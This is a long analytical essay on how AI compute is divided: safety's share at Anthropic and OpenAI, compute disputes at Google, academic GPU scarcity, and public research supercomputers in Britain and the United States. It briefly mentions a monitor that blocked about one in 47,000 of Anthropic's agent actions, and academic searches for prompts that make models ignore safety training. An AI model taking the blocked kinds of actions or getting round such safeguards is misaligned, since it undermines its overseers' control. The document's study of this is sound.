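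A single week is a short sample because safety's share of research compute can change as training runs start and stop. Suppose a company uses 100 units of research compute in one week, 6 of them for safety. If a 40-unit training run then ends and those chips move to serving customers, safety has 6 of the remaining 60 units the following week. Its share rises to 10 percent, even though safety researchers have no more chips than before. A new training run would lower the share in the same way.

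The estimate also depends on how Anthropic labelled each job. Gan describes the labels as best-effort, and many jobs serve both safety and the product. The July figure is Anthropic's own estimate, but the company has promised to let outside evaluators work inside it and check measurements like this one.

The 6 percent is a share of research compute, so it excludes safety checks that run while a model is serving customers. Anthropic's staff also use models for work that needs monitoring. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic has a system that inspects its agents' actions before they take effect. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August and found that the system had blocked about one in 47,000. Counting such monitoring as safety work would give a larger share than counting research alone, as it would at OpenAI,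 where monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the compute of the work it covers.

Anthropic cautions against reading the 6 percent as a measure of its overall effort on safety, arguing that safety research usually needs less compute than training a leading model. This is reasonable, since a researcher can spend months studying one small model on a few chips and add little to the compute total. A low share could mean that managers give the safety teams too little compute, or that the teams don't need much more.

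But the argument gets weaker as AI takes over research. IT之家 reports that Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, though it did none of the measured work entirely by itself. When agents do most of the thinking as well as the coding, the amount of work a team can do depends increasingly on how many agents it has the compute to run. A safety team with 6 percent of the chips would then struggle to do much more than 6 percent of the research.

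### From research compute to all compute

Multiplying safety's share of research compute by research's share of all compute gives safety's share of the whole. The first number is 6 percent. Anthropic has not separated research from internal use and free users in its accounts, so the second has to be an assumption:

| Assumed research share of all compute | Basis for the assumption | Safety share of all compute |
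|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | Estimate for OpenAI in 2025 | 3.0 percent |
| 60 percent | Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic in 2025 | 3.6 percent |
| 73 percent | Everything outside paying customers, first half of 2026 | 4.4 percent |

The bottom row counts free users and internal use as research, which makes the result too high. But paying customers account for at most 27 percent, so the remainder could be more than 73 percent. A figure between 3 and 4.5 percent seems likely if the week in July was typical and dollars are a fair guide to computing power.

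That is far below the 20 percent that OpenAI promised. If research used 73 percent of Anthropic's compute, safety would need about 27 percent of research compute to reach 20 percent of the total, more than four times its share in July.

In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates for Epoch AI that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which includes the sampled week. Safety research's share of 3 to 4.4 percent would be roughly $300 million to $440 million. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute for all purposes in 2023, the year the Superalignment team began work. If these rough figures are right, its safety researchers now use about as much compute in three months, measured by cost, as the entire company used in that year.

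Three hundred million dollars a quarter pays for experiments that no university could attempt. But You finds that Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year, and most of the growth goes to building and selling the models that the safety researchers are trying to understand. To keep even a 4 percent share, safety teams must also find useful ways to spend four times as much on compute each year.

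### OpenAI's split and the missing figures

OpenAI put about three quarters of its 2024 compute spending into research and development, according to an estimate that Gan takes from You's earlier analysis, *Most of OpenAI's 2024 Compute Went to Experiments*. Gan also cites an Epoch AI estimate that research and development took only about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

If both estimates are right, OpenAI shifted compute towards its customers at a time when Anthropic was, if anything, shifting it away from them. The estimates use different methods, so the contrast may be smaller than it looks. Such shifts still matter for any promise a company makes about research compute. A company that promised 6 percent of its research compute to safety could keep that promise and still cut safety's share of all its compute by a third, from 4.5 percent to 3 percent, if research fell from three quarters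 of the total to half.

The 2024 split also allows a rough comparison of how much compute the two companies gave to safety. Former members of OpenAI's Superalignment team told the New Yorker that the team had 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute. If three quarters of the total went to research, that was about 1.3 to 2.7 percent of research compute, less than half of Anthropic's 6 percent. But the OpenAI figure covers one team in 2023 and 2024, while Anthropic's covers safety work across the company in 2026. OpenAI had other people working on safety, and including their compute would narrow the gap by an unknown amount.

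Gan's figures on how companies split their compute cover only OpenAI and Anthropic, and only Anthropic's include a share for safety. Gan cites no figures from Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, though such figures may exist. An outsider can't use Gan's figures to rank the five companies by their commitment to safety research, because the only safety share, 6 percent, is an estimate for a single week at Anthropic.

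### The dispute at Google

Noam Shazeer is one of the eight inventors of the transformer, the design used in most modern language models. He left Google in 2021 to run a start-up, Character.AI. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought him back. He became a vice president of engineering and co-leader of Gemini, the company's main family of AI models.

Even Shazeer could not be sure of getting chips. Less than two years after returning to Google, he told one of his teams in a note that the company had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, according to *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, The Wall Street Journal, 9 October 2026). He left for OpenAI shortly afterwards.

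The order of events suggests that the cut contributed to Shazeer's departure, but doesn't prove it. He announced the move on 17 June. In the statement quoted in *OpenAI Hires Google Gemini AI Guru* (Haranas, 2026), he said he was proud of his team at Google and that leaving was a difficult decision. He did not mention compute, but people rarely complain about an employer in a farewell message, so the omission isn't strong evidence either way. He may also have wanted the job itself. *Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI* (Chang, 2026) reports that at OpenAI he would concentrate on research into how to build models. QbitAI states flatly that he left for lack of compute, which goes further than the Journal's account.

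QbitAI also describes a wider struggle over compute inside Google. It reports that Demis Hassabis had long complained that his projects had too little, and that this contributed to his decision to step down as chief executive of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. It also reports that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes intervenes to move resources to projects he considers important. These reports are second-hand and need more caution than the story about Shazeer's note.

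Google is short of computing power even though few companies own more AI chips, because it has more uses for them than a company like Anthropic does. It runs AI in its own products, rents out chips through its cloud business and supplies some to Anthropic, whose models compete with Gemini. A Google research team therefore competes for chips with other teams at Google and with paying customers, including Anthropic. Anthropic, in turn, worries that Google will put its own needs first.

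### Whether companies single out safety teams

Shazeer's case is a reason to doubt that AI companies cut safety research first when chips run short, even after the Superalignment affair. He worked on making models more capable, he helped lead his company's flagship model, and his employer had spent a large sum to get him back. If one of his teams could lose compute to another project, a safety team's loss of compute does not by itself show that managers place little value on safety.

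Research as a whole gets a large share of compute, but safety gets only a small part of that share. Anthropic kept most of its compute from paying customers while demand exceeded supply, and OpenAI used three quarters of its 2024 compute for research and development. These figures don't fit well with the explanation that chips go to whatever will earn money soon, at the expense of every other team. Companies that cared only about this year's sales would have used most of their compute to serve customers. At Anthropic, the chips that safety researchers don't get go mostly to other research.

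Companies may still favour research that improves the next model over research whose benefits come later. This would explain why the Superalignment team did badly, since it was preparing for systems that did not exist yet. It might also explain Shazeer's loss, but only if his team was working on something distant and the winning project was close to release. If both teams were working on the next Gemini, the dispute was only about how best to improve it.

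The influence of a project's backers explains both cases better. Most of Kahn's sources said that the Superalignment team's access to chips got worse after Ilya Sutskever lost his standing at OpenAI. At Google, if QbitAI is right, a project's fortunes can depend on whether Brin likes it. Managers who allocate chips this way may have nothing against safety, but safety teams could still lose out more often than others, because a senior executive whose reputation depends on the next model has more reason to fight for the people building it.

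The cases can't show how much of this is bias against safety. Showing that would require comparing what a safety team requested and received with what another team doing equally long-term research requested and received, in the same company and quarter. According to the OpenAI accounts, executives repeatedly refused the Superalignment team's requests for extra GPUs, but nobody has published how often they refused other teams. Anthropic has published what its safety researchers used in one week of July, but not what they requested. The published figure would be the same whether they asked for 6 percent of research compute and received all of it, which would mean they had no shortage, or asked for 15 percent and managers refused more than half.

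## University researchers during and after the 2023 GPU shortage

Universities entered the GPU shortage of 2023 with few chips of their own and little money to buy more. Within months of OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, technology companies and start-ups were all trying to buy the same Nvidia hardware. Supplies recovered in 2024, but most university researchers seem to have gained little. They still had only a handful of GPUs, as they had before the shortage.

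### Waiting for the H100

Demand was highest for Nvidia's H100, which trains models a little over twice as fast as its predecessor, the A100. At the worst point, buyers waited eight to eleven months for delivery, so a university group could have spent almost half of a two-year grant waiting for its hardware. TrendForce (2024) reported that by late February 2024 the wait had fallen to three or four months and some companies that had bought large numbers of H100s were reselling them. Tom's Hardware's *Wait times for Nvidia's AI GPUs eases to three to four months* suggests that TSMC, which makes the chips, may have expanded faster than expected, and that American export rules may have freed chips that Nvidia could no longer sell in China. Dell's general manager in Taiwan later put the wait at eight to twelve weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's H100 AI GPU shortages ease as lead times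 drop*.

Renting servers was no easier. IT Brew's *Major cloud providers can't keep up with demand for AI hardware* (2023) quotes an engineer at a venture capital firm who said in April 2023 that nobody could get the servers without an existing contract or advance payment. Customers had reserved many servers around the clock, so some GPUs sat idle when those customers were not using them.

By August the largest cloud providers had almost no capacity left for new customers who wanted hundreds of H100s. *Nvidia H100 GPUs* (2023), a widely shared blog post that relies heavily on anonymous sources, reported that Microsoft and Google had effectively run out and that Amazon was close. New AI companies were signing three-year contracts worth $10 million to $50 million. One of the post's sources said that even Microsoft's own staff had to queue for GPUs.

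A server with eight H100s cost between $300,000 and $380,000 at the time. Nvidia raised its prices to some extent, but according to the post, it mostly chose which customers to supply instead of raising prices until demand fell to match supply. The chips were therefore harder to get than the price suggests. A university with $350,000 to spend still had to persuade a seller to choose it over a cloud company that wanted thousands of chips.

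Eric Jonas taught computer science at the University of Chicago until June 2023, when he left to start an AI drug discovery company. He had found it frustrating to get GPUs for university projects, and was shocked to find that a start-up had just as much trouble. He told a reporter that he needed only 64 GPUs for six hours at a time, according to Deccan Herald's *The desperate hunt for AI boom's most indispensable prize*. That is 384 GPU-hours, which would cost less than $2,000 even at $5 per GPU-hour, but he had trouble finding anyone who would sell him such a small amount.

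Other small users were in the same position. When two founders in San Francisco announced that they had 512 H100s to rent out in small amounts, they received hundreds of messages, some of them from graduate students and research organisations. Inflection AI, a single start-up, had announced that it had acquired 22,000 H100s. Reporters that summer mostly interviewed founders and investors, so there is much less direct evidence of how long university groups waited. The best evidence about universities comes from surveys, but none of the main ones took place at the height of the shortage.

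### How many GPUs academics have

*Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. The survey ran in July 2021, so its figures describe the field before the shortage. Of the 312 respondents from universities and companies, 229 said how many GPUs they could use.

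Of those 229, 62 percent had fewer than eight GPUs. Fifteen people, or 6.6 percent, had more than 100 each and together held 85.6 percent of the roughly 11,200 GPUs in the survey. They averaged about 640 GPUs each, while everyone else averaged between seven and eight. Colleagues who share a cluster may each have counted the same machines, which would exaggerate the concentration. Still, 57 percent of participants said a lack of computing power had stopped them from running an experiment important to one of their projects in the previous year.

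Large companies had the highest proportion of people with unusually many GPUs, but Lee and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two types of job. The survey may have been too small to detect one, since it had only 229 answers across five types of job, and a few extreme values can distort the averages. Still, it suggests that many people in industry also had only a few GPUs.

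The most detailed data on university researchers' access to computing power date from April 2024, when H100s had become much easier to buy. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions in several countries for *$100K or 100 Days* (2024). The typical respondent could use about four GPUs for a few days at a time. Better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks, or eight to sixteen for days. Only 10 percent had any access to H100s, and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing.

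Some respondents could do less than even these numbers suggest. One waited up to two or three days for GPUs, and another said waits got much longer before conference deadlines. In 41 percent of cases, the university's cluster could not run one job across several machines, so researchers could not combine GPUs in different servers to work on a larger model. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing at three out of five or lower. The sample of 50 was small, and Khandelwal and colleagues recruited through social media, academic chat groups and word of mouth, which may have attracted people with a grievance.

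Published papers give a similar figure. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined 5,889 foundation model papers accepted by eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. Foundation models are the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The median paper used four GPUs, and typical use stayed steady over the three years. The mean was 46 because a few papers used far more.

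Only about one paper in six stated how many GPUs it used, so the median comes from a minority of papers that may not be representative. Hao and colleagues checked part of their data by surveying authors. Among 140 papers with both a published and a survey figure, 46 percent of authors said they had used more GPUs than the paper listed, often for experiments they left out. Researchers who plan a project from published numbers are therefore likely to request too few GPUs.

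The three studies covered different people and counted GPUs differently, so they can't show how any one group's access changed. But each found that researchers typically had fewer than eight GPUs, whether in 2021, during the shortage or after it. The shortage made it harder for academics to get more, but GPUs were already scarce for them before it began.

### What a handful of GPUs can do

Four GPUs are enough to train a small language model. Khandelwal and colleagues tested this with Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published the training details. The developers trained the version with one billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 64 GPUs for three days. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that a university group could repeat the training on four A100s in 18 days. It would take 41 days with standard settings, but better use of the chips' memory and faster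 software shorten it.

They timed a few training steps and extrapolated to a full run, so the estimates leave out crashes and failed attempts. On the same four A100s, a model with 2.8 billion parameters would take 71 days to train and one with 6.9 billion would take 170, while companies were training models many times larger. A single A100 could not train the 6.9-billion-parameter model at all, because the model and the data needed to update it would not fit in its memory.

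Those estimates make it possible to work out what a price rise does to a fixed grant. Khandelwal and colleagues put the cost of reserving an eight-A100 server from Amazon for five years at about $650,000, which comes to $1.86 per GPU-hour. Suppose a group has $60,000 for computing and the hourly price then doubles:

| Model size | GPU-hours for one training run | Runs at $1.86 an hour | Runs at $3.72 an hour |
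|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 1,728 | 18 | 9 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | 6,720 | 4 | 2 |
| 6.9 billion parameters | 14,784 | 2 | 1 |

At the smallest size, the group could have compared six sets of training data before the price rise, with three runs of each to check that the differences were not due to luck. Now it can compare three sets. At the largest size, it could have trained two models that differed in one respect and measured the effect of that difference. Now it can train only one, so that experiment is impossible even though the grant still buys half as many hours as before. A real group would probably do worse than the table suggests, because short rentals usually cost more per hour than five-year reservations.

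Most academics have no cloud budget, so a rise in rental prices would not affect them directly. They use machines that their universities own. Khandelwal and colleagues calculate that owning an eight-A100 server costs less than $200,000, under a third of the price of renting one for five years. A group that bought its server before a shortage can keep working at no extra cost. The shortage affects the group when its hardware needs replacing, or if colleagues who can no longer afford to rent start using the same cluster and make the queues longer.

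### How fast the gap is growing

American universities are adding computing power more slowly than national laboratories and technology companies. In *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared high-performance computing (HPC) at more than 50 leading American research institutions with that of the other two groups. They estimate that between 2020 and 2025 capacity grew by about 18 percent a year at universities, 43 percent at national laboratories and 78 percent in industry. Over five years, those rates would multiply capacity by about 2.3 at universities, 6 at the laboratories and 18 in industry, so the ratio of industry's capacity to that of universities would grow almost eightfold.

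These rates are rough. Shu and colleagues also write that the laboratories' leading machines doubled in speed about every 18 months, which would be growth of 59 percent a year instead of 43. For industry they cite machines rated on the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses, but they rate the laboratories' machines on the high-precision arithmetic that scientific simulations need. The same chip scores much higher on low-precision arithmetic, so the industrial rate may be too high. They also counted only shared campus machines, not servers belonging to a single professor's group. Even so, the errors would have to be large to close the gap between 18 and 78 percent.

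In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) studied 650 notable models, meaning ones that were heavily cited, historically important or the best of their time. Among the quarter that used the most compute relative to other models of the same period, the share produced by academic laboratories fell from about 65 percent in the early 2010s to about 10 percent by the early 2020s. In 2022 companies working without academic partners produced 81 percent of these models.

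### How the divide changes what academics study

Concern about this compute divide between industrial and academic researchers predates the shortage. In a 2020 paper, *The De-democratization of AI*, Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed claimed that elite universities had been crowding less prestigious ones out of the top AI conferences since 2012, partly because they had better access to compute. The divide therefore also exists between universities, and an average for all academics does not show the difference between rich and poor departments.

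Besiroglu and colleagues studied whether academics have moved away from compute-intensive subjects. They counted how often abstracts from 2012 to 2021 used terms such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in the 25 largest subfields of machine learning, which had about 1.2 million publications. Where such terms became 10 percent more common, the proportion of papers by purely academic teams fell by 1.7 percent on average, and by 2.8 percent in language modelling. The pattern is clearest among foundation models, where companies alone produced 16 of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, and universities alone produced one.

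This is a correlation, and compute may not be the whole cause. Companies hire researchers for subjects that promise commercial products, and language models are both commercially useful and expensive to train. Academics may also leave a subject once dozens of companies are working on it, because small improvements to a known method rarely lead to a new scientific idea. Besiroglu and colleagues mention both differences in motive. But cost probably played some part, because the biggest training runs far exceed any academic budget.

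Academics have responded by studying models that companies release. In 2018 Google published BERT, a language model that anyone could download, and the number of papers using it at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. Hao and colleagues found that a few years later, Meta's Llama models were the most widely used in foundation-model papers. A company that releases a model can thus influence what hundreds of university groups work on.

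Academics have therefore stayed in the field but largely given up pre-training, the expensive first stage that gives a model most of its knowledge. Hao and colleagues collected roughly 6,500 papers, including some that a conference rejected or the authors withdrew. About three quarters had a senior author at a university, but only 13 percent dealt with pre-training. Most of the others were about adapting finished models or examining how they behave. Pre-training was the only category in which researchers used significantly more GPUs.

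This division of labour affects who can check the companies' claims. When OpenAI published CLIP, a model that links images to text, researchers attributed much of its success to one feature of its training method. More careful experiments later showed that the feature mattered less than they had thought, a correction that took three years by Khandelwal and colleagues' count. Finding such an error requires training several versions of a model that differ in a single respect. Khandelwal and colleagues argue that universities are ideal for this work but often avoid it because they assume they can't afford it.

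More hardware doesn't guarantee better research. At the one conference that publishes its rejected submissions, Hao and colleagues found that accepted papers used more GPUs on average than rejected ones, but the two groups' GPU use overlapped heavily. Institutions with more total computing power produced more heavily cited papers, which may partly reflect their reputations and staff. Some papers from institutions with little compute were also highly cited.

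### Which safety research academics can do

Safety research splits in much the same way. A university group can usually afford to study a finished model of moderate size. It can look inside the model for the source of a behaviour, search for prompts that make it ignore its safety training, or retrain it slightly and see what changes. In Khandelwal and colleagues' survey, 57 percent of respondents already used GPUs to analyse models. Hao and colleagues found that security papers, a category that includes resistance to deliberate attacks, had a lower median number of GPUs than other papers, though the difference could be due to chance.

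Memory is one limit on such work. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so four 80-gigabyte A100s can hold it with room to spare. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 2,000 gigabytes. An eight-GPU server has only 640, and many researchers use clusters that can't link servers together to provide more. They can shrink the model by storing each parameter less precisely, but this changes the model they are trying to study.

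Experiments on how training makes a model dangerous are harder to afford. For example, to test whether removing texts about biological weapons from the training data keeps a model from learning the subject, a group would have to train at least two models, one with the texts and one without. Both would have to be large enough to learn the subject if the texts were included. The $60,000 grant covers two models with 6.9 billion parameters at the lower price but only one at the higher price. Results from models of that size might not apply to much larger ones.

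Research on supervising the most capable models faces the same obstacle, because a small model may never develop the behaviour that worries researchers. Companies have the hardware for these experiments, and some run them, but they have an interest in the results. Besiroglu and colleagues worry that influential models will get less outside scrutiny as universities fall behind. They recommend that governments give academics more compute and prioritise interpretability, safety and security research. Public research computers and a non-profit cluster for safety research now provide some of this compute.

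### Whether compute is the main constraint

The best evidence against treating compute as academics' main problem comes from *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), a survey of AI researchers in the United States by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The survey received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones, and about two thirds of the people who completed it worked at universities. It covered all of AI, including robotics and computer vision, so its respondents were more varied than the language researchers whom Lee and colleagues questioned.

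In a CSET survey, 90 percent of respondents said specialised knowledge, talent or skills were very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, while 52 percent said the same of large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, half would first hire researchers or programmers, about a fifth would buy more or better compute, and a similar proportion would collect or clean data. Respondents had abandoned or rejected projects for lack of data or people more often than for lack of compute.

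The budget question is the more useful of the two because people can call talent essential even if they have plenty of it, while what they would buy next shows what they are short of. The answers can still mislead, because 82 percent of the academics used computers on their own premises, which many of them didn't have to pay for. Someone who gets GPU time free from the university but pays a programmer's salary out of a grant will naturally spend extra money on the programmer, even if both are scarce.

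CSET also found that academics and industrial researchers reported similar numbers of GPU-hours for their most compute-intensive project, although academics had spent less. But GPU-hours don't reflect differences in chip speed, and Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that academics may have been using cheaper, slower GPUs. Academics were also more likely than people in industry to say their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it.

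The CSET survey predates the shortage, so it can't show the shortage's effects. CSET piloted the questions in late spring 2022 and ran the main survey that summer (CSET, *Compute Survey 2022*), several months before ChatGPT appeared. Fewer than 2 percent of the roughly 31,000 people on CSET's lists answered even part of the survey, and those who did may not have been typical.

Critics can also reply that academics seemed content because they had already chosen topics that needed little compute. Rebecca Gelles and Ronnie Kinoshita, who co-wrote the survey, largely agree. In AIhub's *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), they say that academics with little compute had learned to work without it and had settled into subfields that didn't need much. They add that more compute might help the next group of researchers, or make it possible to solve problems that nobody can now.

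Several of the survey's results fit this explanation. Heavy users of compute worried about access more than light users, and the heaviest users in academia worried more than any other group. Over the previous two years, 76 percent of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project because they lacked compute, which suggests that they were adjusting their plans to the hardware they had. One wrote of "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked" and added that there were several lifetimes' worth of them. A survey about rejected projects also misses the ones that researchers never considered because they knew the cost.

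Hao and colleagues' figures also fit the reply. The typical number of GPUs stayed at about four between 2022 and 2024, even though the models academics studied were growing quickly. If academics had chosen the number of GPUs to suit each question, they would probably have used more over time. A steady number is what one would expect if they started with the GPUs they had and looked for questions to match. Better chips and software could also partly explain why the number didn't rise, because four GPUs did more in 2024 than in 2022.

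It is plausible that academics chose their topics because of compute, but none of this proves it. Some researchers prefer theory or small experiments and would choose them with any budget, and Gelles and colleagues point out that people who like large experiments will both use more compute and worry more about getting it. A proper test would be to give extra compute to randomly chosen applicants and see whether they change topics.

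The disagreement affects what governments should buy. CSET concludes that providing compute alone could widen inequality, since the researchers who already use the most are best placed to use more. It recommends investing in talent as well. Musser (2023), the lead author of CSET's original report on the survey, argued in The Hill that policy should serve AI research as a whole "and not just … a few important but anomalous language models."

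That is reasonable advice for a government that wants to support AI research in general. It suits safety research less well, because safety researchers most need to study the large language models that Musser calls anomalous. The rest of the field has also moved towards these models. Hao and colleagues found that foundation-model papers rose from 2 percent of all papers at the eight conferences they studied in 2022 to almost 35 percent in 2024. CSET was probably right that talent and data limited most AI researchers more than compute did in 2022, but the proportion who work on models that need a lot of compute has risen sharply since.

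### Access in 2026

By 2026 academics had almost disappeared from the top of the field. According to Allen and Taufer's *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), industry produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024, and Epoch AI found none that came from a university. Allen and Taufer still rely on the April 2024 survey by Khandelwal and colleagues for the number of GPUs that an academic can use. The effect of the 2026 shortage on the typical university group is therefore uncertain, though changes in funding and prices give some indication.

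American universities are spending more on computing research, but the increase has gone mainly to the richest departments. Allen and Taufer report that median research spending at doctoral departments rose about 50 percent between 2020 and 2025, before adjusting for inflation. In the latest year, spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while it barely changed in the poorest quarter. These totals cover all research spending, including salaries and computers. By comparison, Anthropic's safety research probably used at least $45.5 million of compute every two weeks in the third quarter of 2026.

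Grants have also become harder to win. In the 2025 fiscal year the National Science Foundation, the main American funder of university computing research, had about as much money as before but made roughly 20 percent fewer new awards. The success rate fell from 26 to 19 percent. Applying takes time, and poorer universities have fewer staff to help. When the Department of Energy offered $293 million for AI in science in March 2026, applicants had about six weeks to meet the first deadline, which favoured universities that already had a team and partners.

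Grant winners can buy less compute when prices rise. H100 rents rose so steeply over the winter that the doubling in the grant example is plausible, although small clusters have lately become cheaper. Universities that own their machines are affected more by the price of new servers, which the memory shortage has pushed up. A department with recent hardware can wait for prices to fall, but one whose GPUs are due for replacement has to pay more or keep using them.

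AI agents have also changed the choice that CSET offered researchers in 2022 between hiring people and buying compute. If an agent can do part of a programmer's work, a group short of programmers can use compute to make up some of the shortfall, as AI companies already do. That could help a small university group more than a large company, because the university group has fewer people. But the group would have to pay for the agents' compute, and in April 2024 most academics had no budget for renting compute.

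## Public research computers in Britain and the United States

Most academics have no budget for renting chips, but some can get free time on computers that a government has paid for. Britain's main scheme is the AI Research Resource (AIRR). The United States has the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot and an older programme called ACCESS, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) leads both. Because researchers don't pay for time on public computers, a jump in rental prices does not reduce what a successful applicant gets. A shortage can still increase the number of applicants and the price of the next machine.

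### Britain's AI Research Resource

AIRR began with a £250 million investment and two supercomputers. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 superchips, each combining a GPU about as fast as an H100 with a conventional processor. Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, had 1,024 Intel GPUs. Universities, other public researchers and small and medium-sized companies can apply to use the machines, according to the government's guide for applicants, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*.

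Neither Isambard-AI nor Dawn helped researchers much during the 2023 shortage. In July 2024 Isambard-AI was still under construction, and Dawn offered about 400 chips to a limited group of early users, according to a minister's answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By then companies were reselling spare H100s. AIRR opened fully in July 2025, a few months before rents began to climb again.

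In January 2025 the government announced that it would expand AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030. DSIT (2026), the science ministry at the time, put the cost at over £1 billion and set aside up to £750 million more for a separate national supercomputer in Edinburgh. AIRR first grew visibly in June 2026, when Cambridge launched Zenith, a machine it built with Dell and the chip designer AMD. Zenith replaced Dawn and increased Cambridge's supercomputing power sixfold, according to the health technology outlet HTN. If one of Dawn's chips is about as powerful as one of Isambard-AI's, AIRR is now roughly 1.8 times its 2025 size.

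### Who used it, and whether there was enough

In November 2026 the government published an evaluation of AIRR's first stage by London Economics, a consultancy. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, reports that universities were the heaviest users, with 43 of them responsible for 414 projects. About two fifths of all users said that access had led to a new innovation, product or service, and the vast majority thought the benefits outweighed the time it took to get access. These answers come from people who were given access, so they are a poor guide to how applicants in general fared.

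The consultants also found that capacity was enough to meet demand during the period they studied. This is surprising because British academics, like those elsewhere, complain about a lack of GPUs. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs Bristol's supercomputing centre, said that use of Isambard-AI had exceeded his expectations and that demand had been "pent up". The machine served around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in its first year, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*.

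The application rules probably explain part of the difference. Gateway, AIRR's entry route for academics, allows each project at most 10,000 GPU-hours. The government announced a call for more ambitious research, the *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), on 30 June and closed it on 7 July. Researchers who missed that call, or who needed more hours than the rules allowed, may not appear in the demand figures.

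Start-ups requested far more computing time once the government allowed them to apply. Sovereign AI, a £500 million state fund for British AI companies, offers each firm it supports up to a million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI. Within three months it had received over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU-hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI would produce about 48 million GPU-hours a year if every chip ran continuously.

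Because the hours are free, companies have good reason to ask for a lot, so the 67 million overstates what they need. But London Economics also concluded that demand was starting to look "constrained by system capacity", and Salmon names the Sovereign AI allocations as a particular cause. In June 2026 the fund doubled the AIRR compute available to its companies. Zenith opened the same month, so academics may not have lost any time as a result. Still, a single million-hour award uses as much computing time as a hundred Gateway projects.

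The government published a demand forecast by the consultancy Technopolis alongside the evaluation. Technopolis estimated that Britain uses 33 to 40 billion H100-hours of AI compute a year and that annual demand will reach 1.1 trillion by 2031, about 30 times as much. It also estimated that national facilities meet around 15 percent of current demand for advanced compute and account for just under a third of academic use.

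These numbers are inconsistent. Using 33 billion hours a year would take about 3.8 million H100s running constantly, or roughly a quarter of all the AI compute that Epoch AI estimates was operating worldwide at the end of 2025. Fifteen percent of 33 billion hours is about 5 billion, more than a hundred times what Isambard-AI can supply in a year. The 15 percent may measure something narrower. Technopolis acknowledges that its survey probably over-represents people who already use national machines, which would raise the percentage. A more reliable finding is that almost half of the users who responded relied on local or private clusters, so AIRR adds to what universities own but can't replace it.

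### From application to running job

Suppose a British university group wants to compare a model trained with texts about biological weapons to one trained without them. The group has four GPUs and has never used a supercomputer, so it applies through Gateway, which exists partly for first-time users.

To apply, one member of the group registers on the AIRR portal, according to *How to apply* from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder. The application must show that the group will do the work in Britain and aims to benefit the country. A successful group gets up to 10,000 GPU-hours, which it must use within three months of the project's start.

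The group then moves its data and code to the machine and adapts the software, which can take days because the GH200's conventional processor differs from those in most university servers. After a short trial, a researcher submits the full job to a scheduler, a program that holds each request in a queue until enough chips are free. The hours the job uses count against the group's allowance. Any delay in preparing the code leaves less of the three months for running it.

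Over those months, 10,000 hours is equivalent to running fewer than five GPUs continuously, hardly more than the four the group already has. The advantage is that the group can use many chips at once. It could run 64 of them for six and a half days, or use 25 for more than two weeks to examine an open model with a trillion parameters, which its own GPUs could not load.

The planned experiment is slightly too big. A model with 6.9 billion parameters would need around 7,000 hours on chips twice as fast as the A100, by Khandelwal and colleagues' estimates, so the two models the group needs would take about 14,000 hours. AIRR's Innovator route offered between 50,000 and 150,000 hours but closed to applications in January 2026. The Rapid Access route offers up to 20,000 hours but accepts only companies. The group would have to train smaller models, win a second award or wait for a suitable call.

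In July, the government updated the *AI Research Resource* (2026) page with a call for projects that need cloud computing. The call may have filled some of this gap.

### The American programmes

ACCESS lets researchers and graduate students use a national network of NSF-funded computers for free. It has four tiers, and larger requests require more paperwork. According to the University of Houston's *NSF ACCESS*, Explore requests, which are for small amounts of computing time, get an answer in one or two business days. Discover requires a one-page proposal and Accelerate a three-page one. Maximize, for the largest projects, requires a detailed proposal and has only two review rounds a year.

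The fast tier suits people who need a few chips at short notice and would otherwise fare badly in a shortage. But the more compute a project needs, the longer the wait. ACCESS judges requests on merit and describes its role as "curation" when demand exceeds supply, so large projects get compute based on a panel's opinion rather than the market price.

NSF launched the NAIRR pilot in January 2024 for two years, with computers from federal agencies and contributions from companies. CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot* counted about 29,000 GPUs in the systems available early on. All the hardware together equalled only about 5,000 H100s, so most of the GPUs were evidently old or slow.

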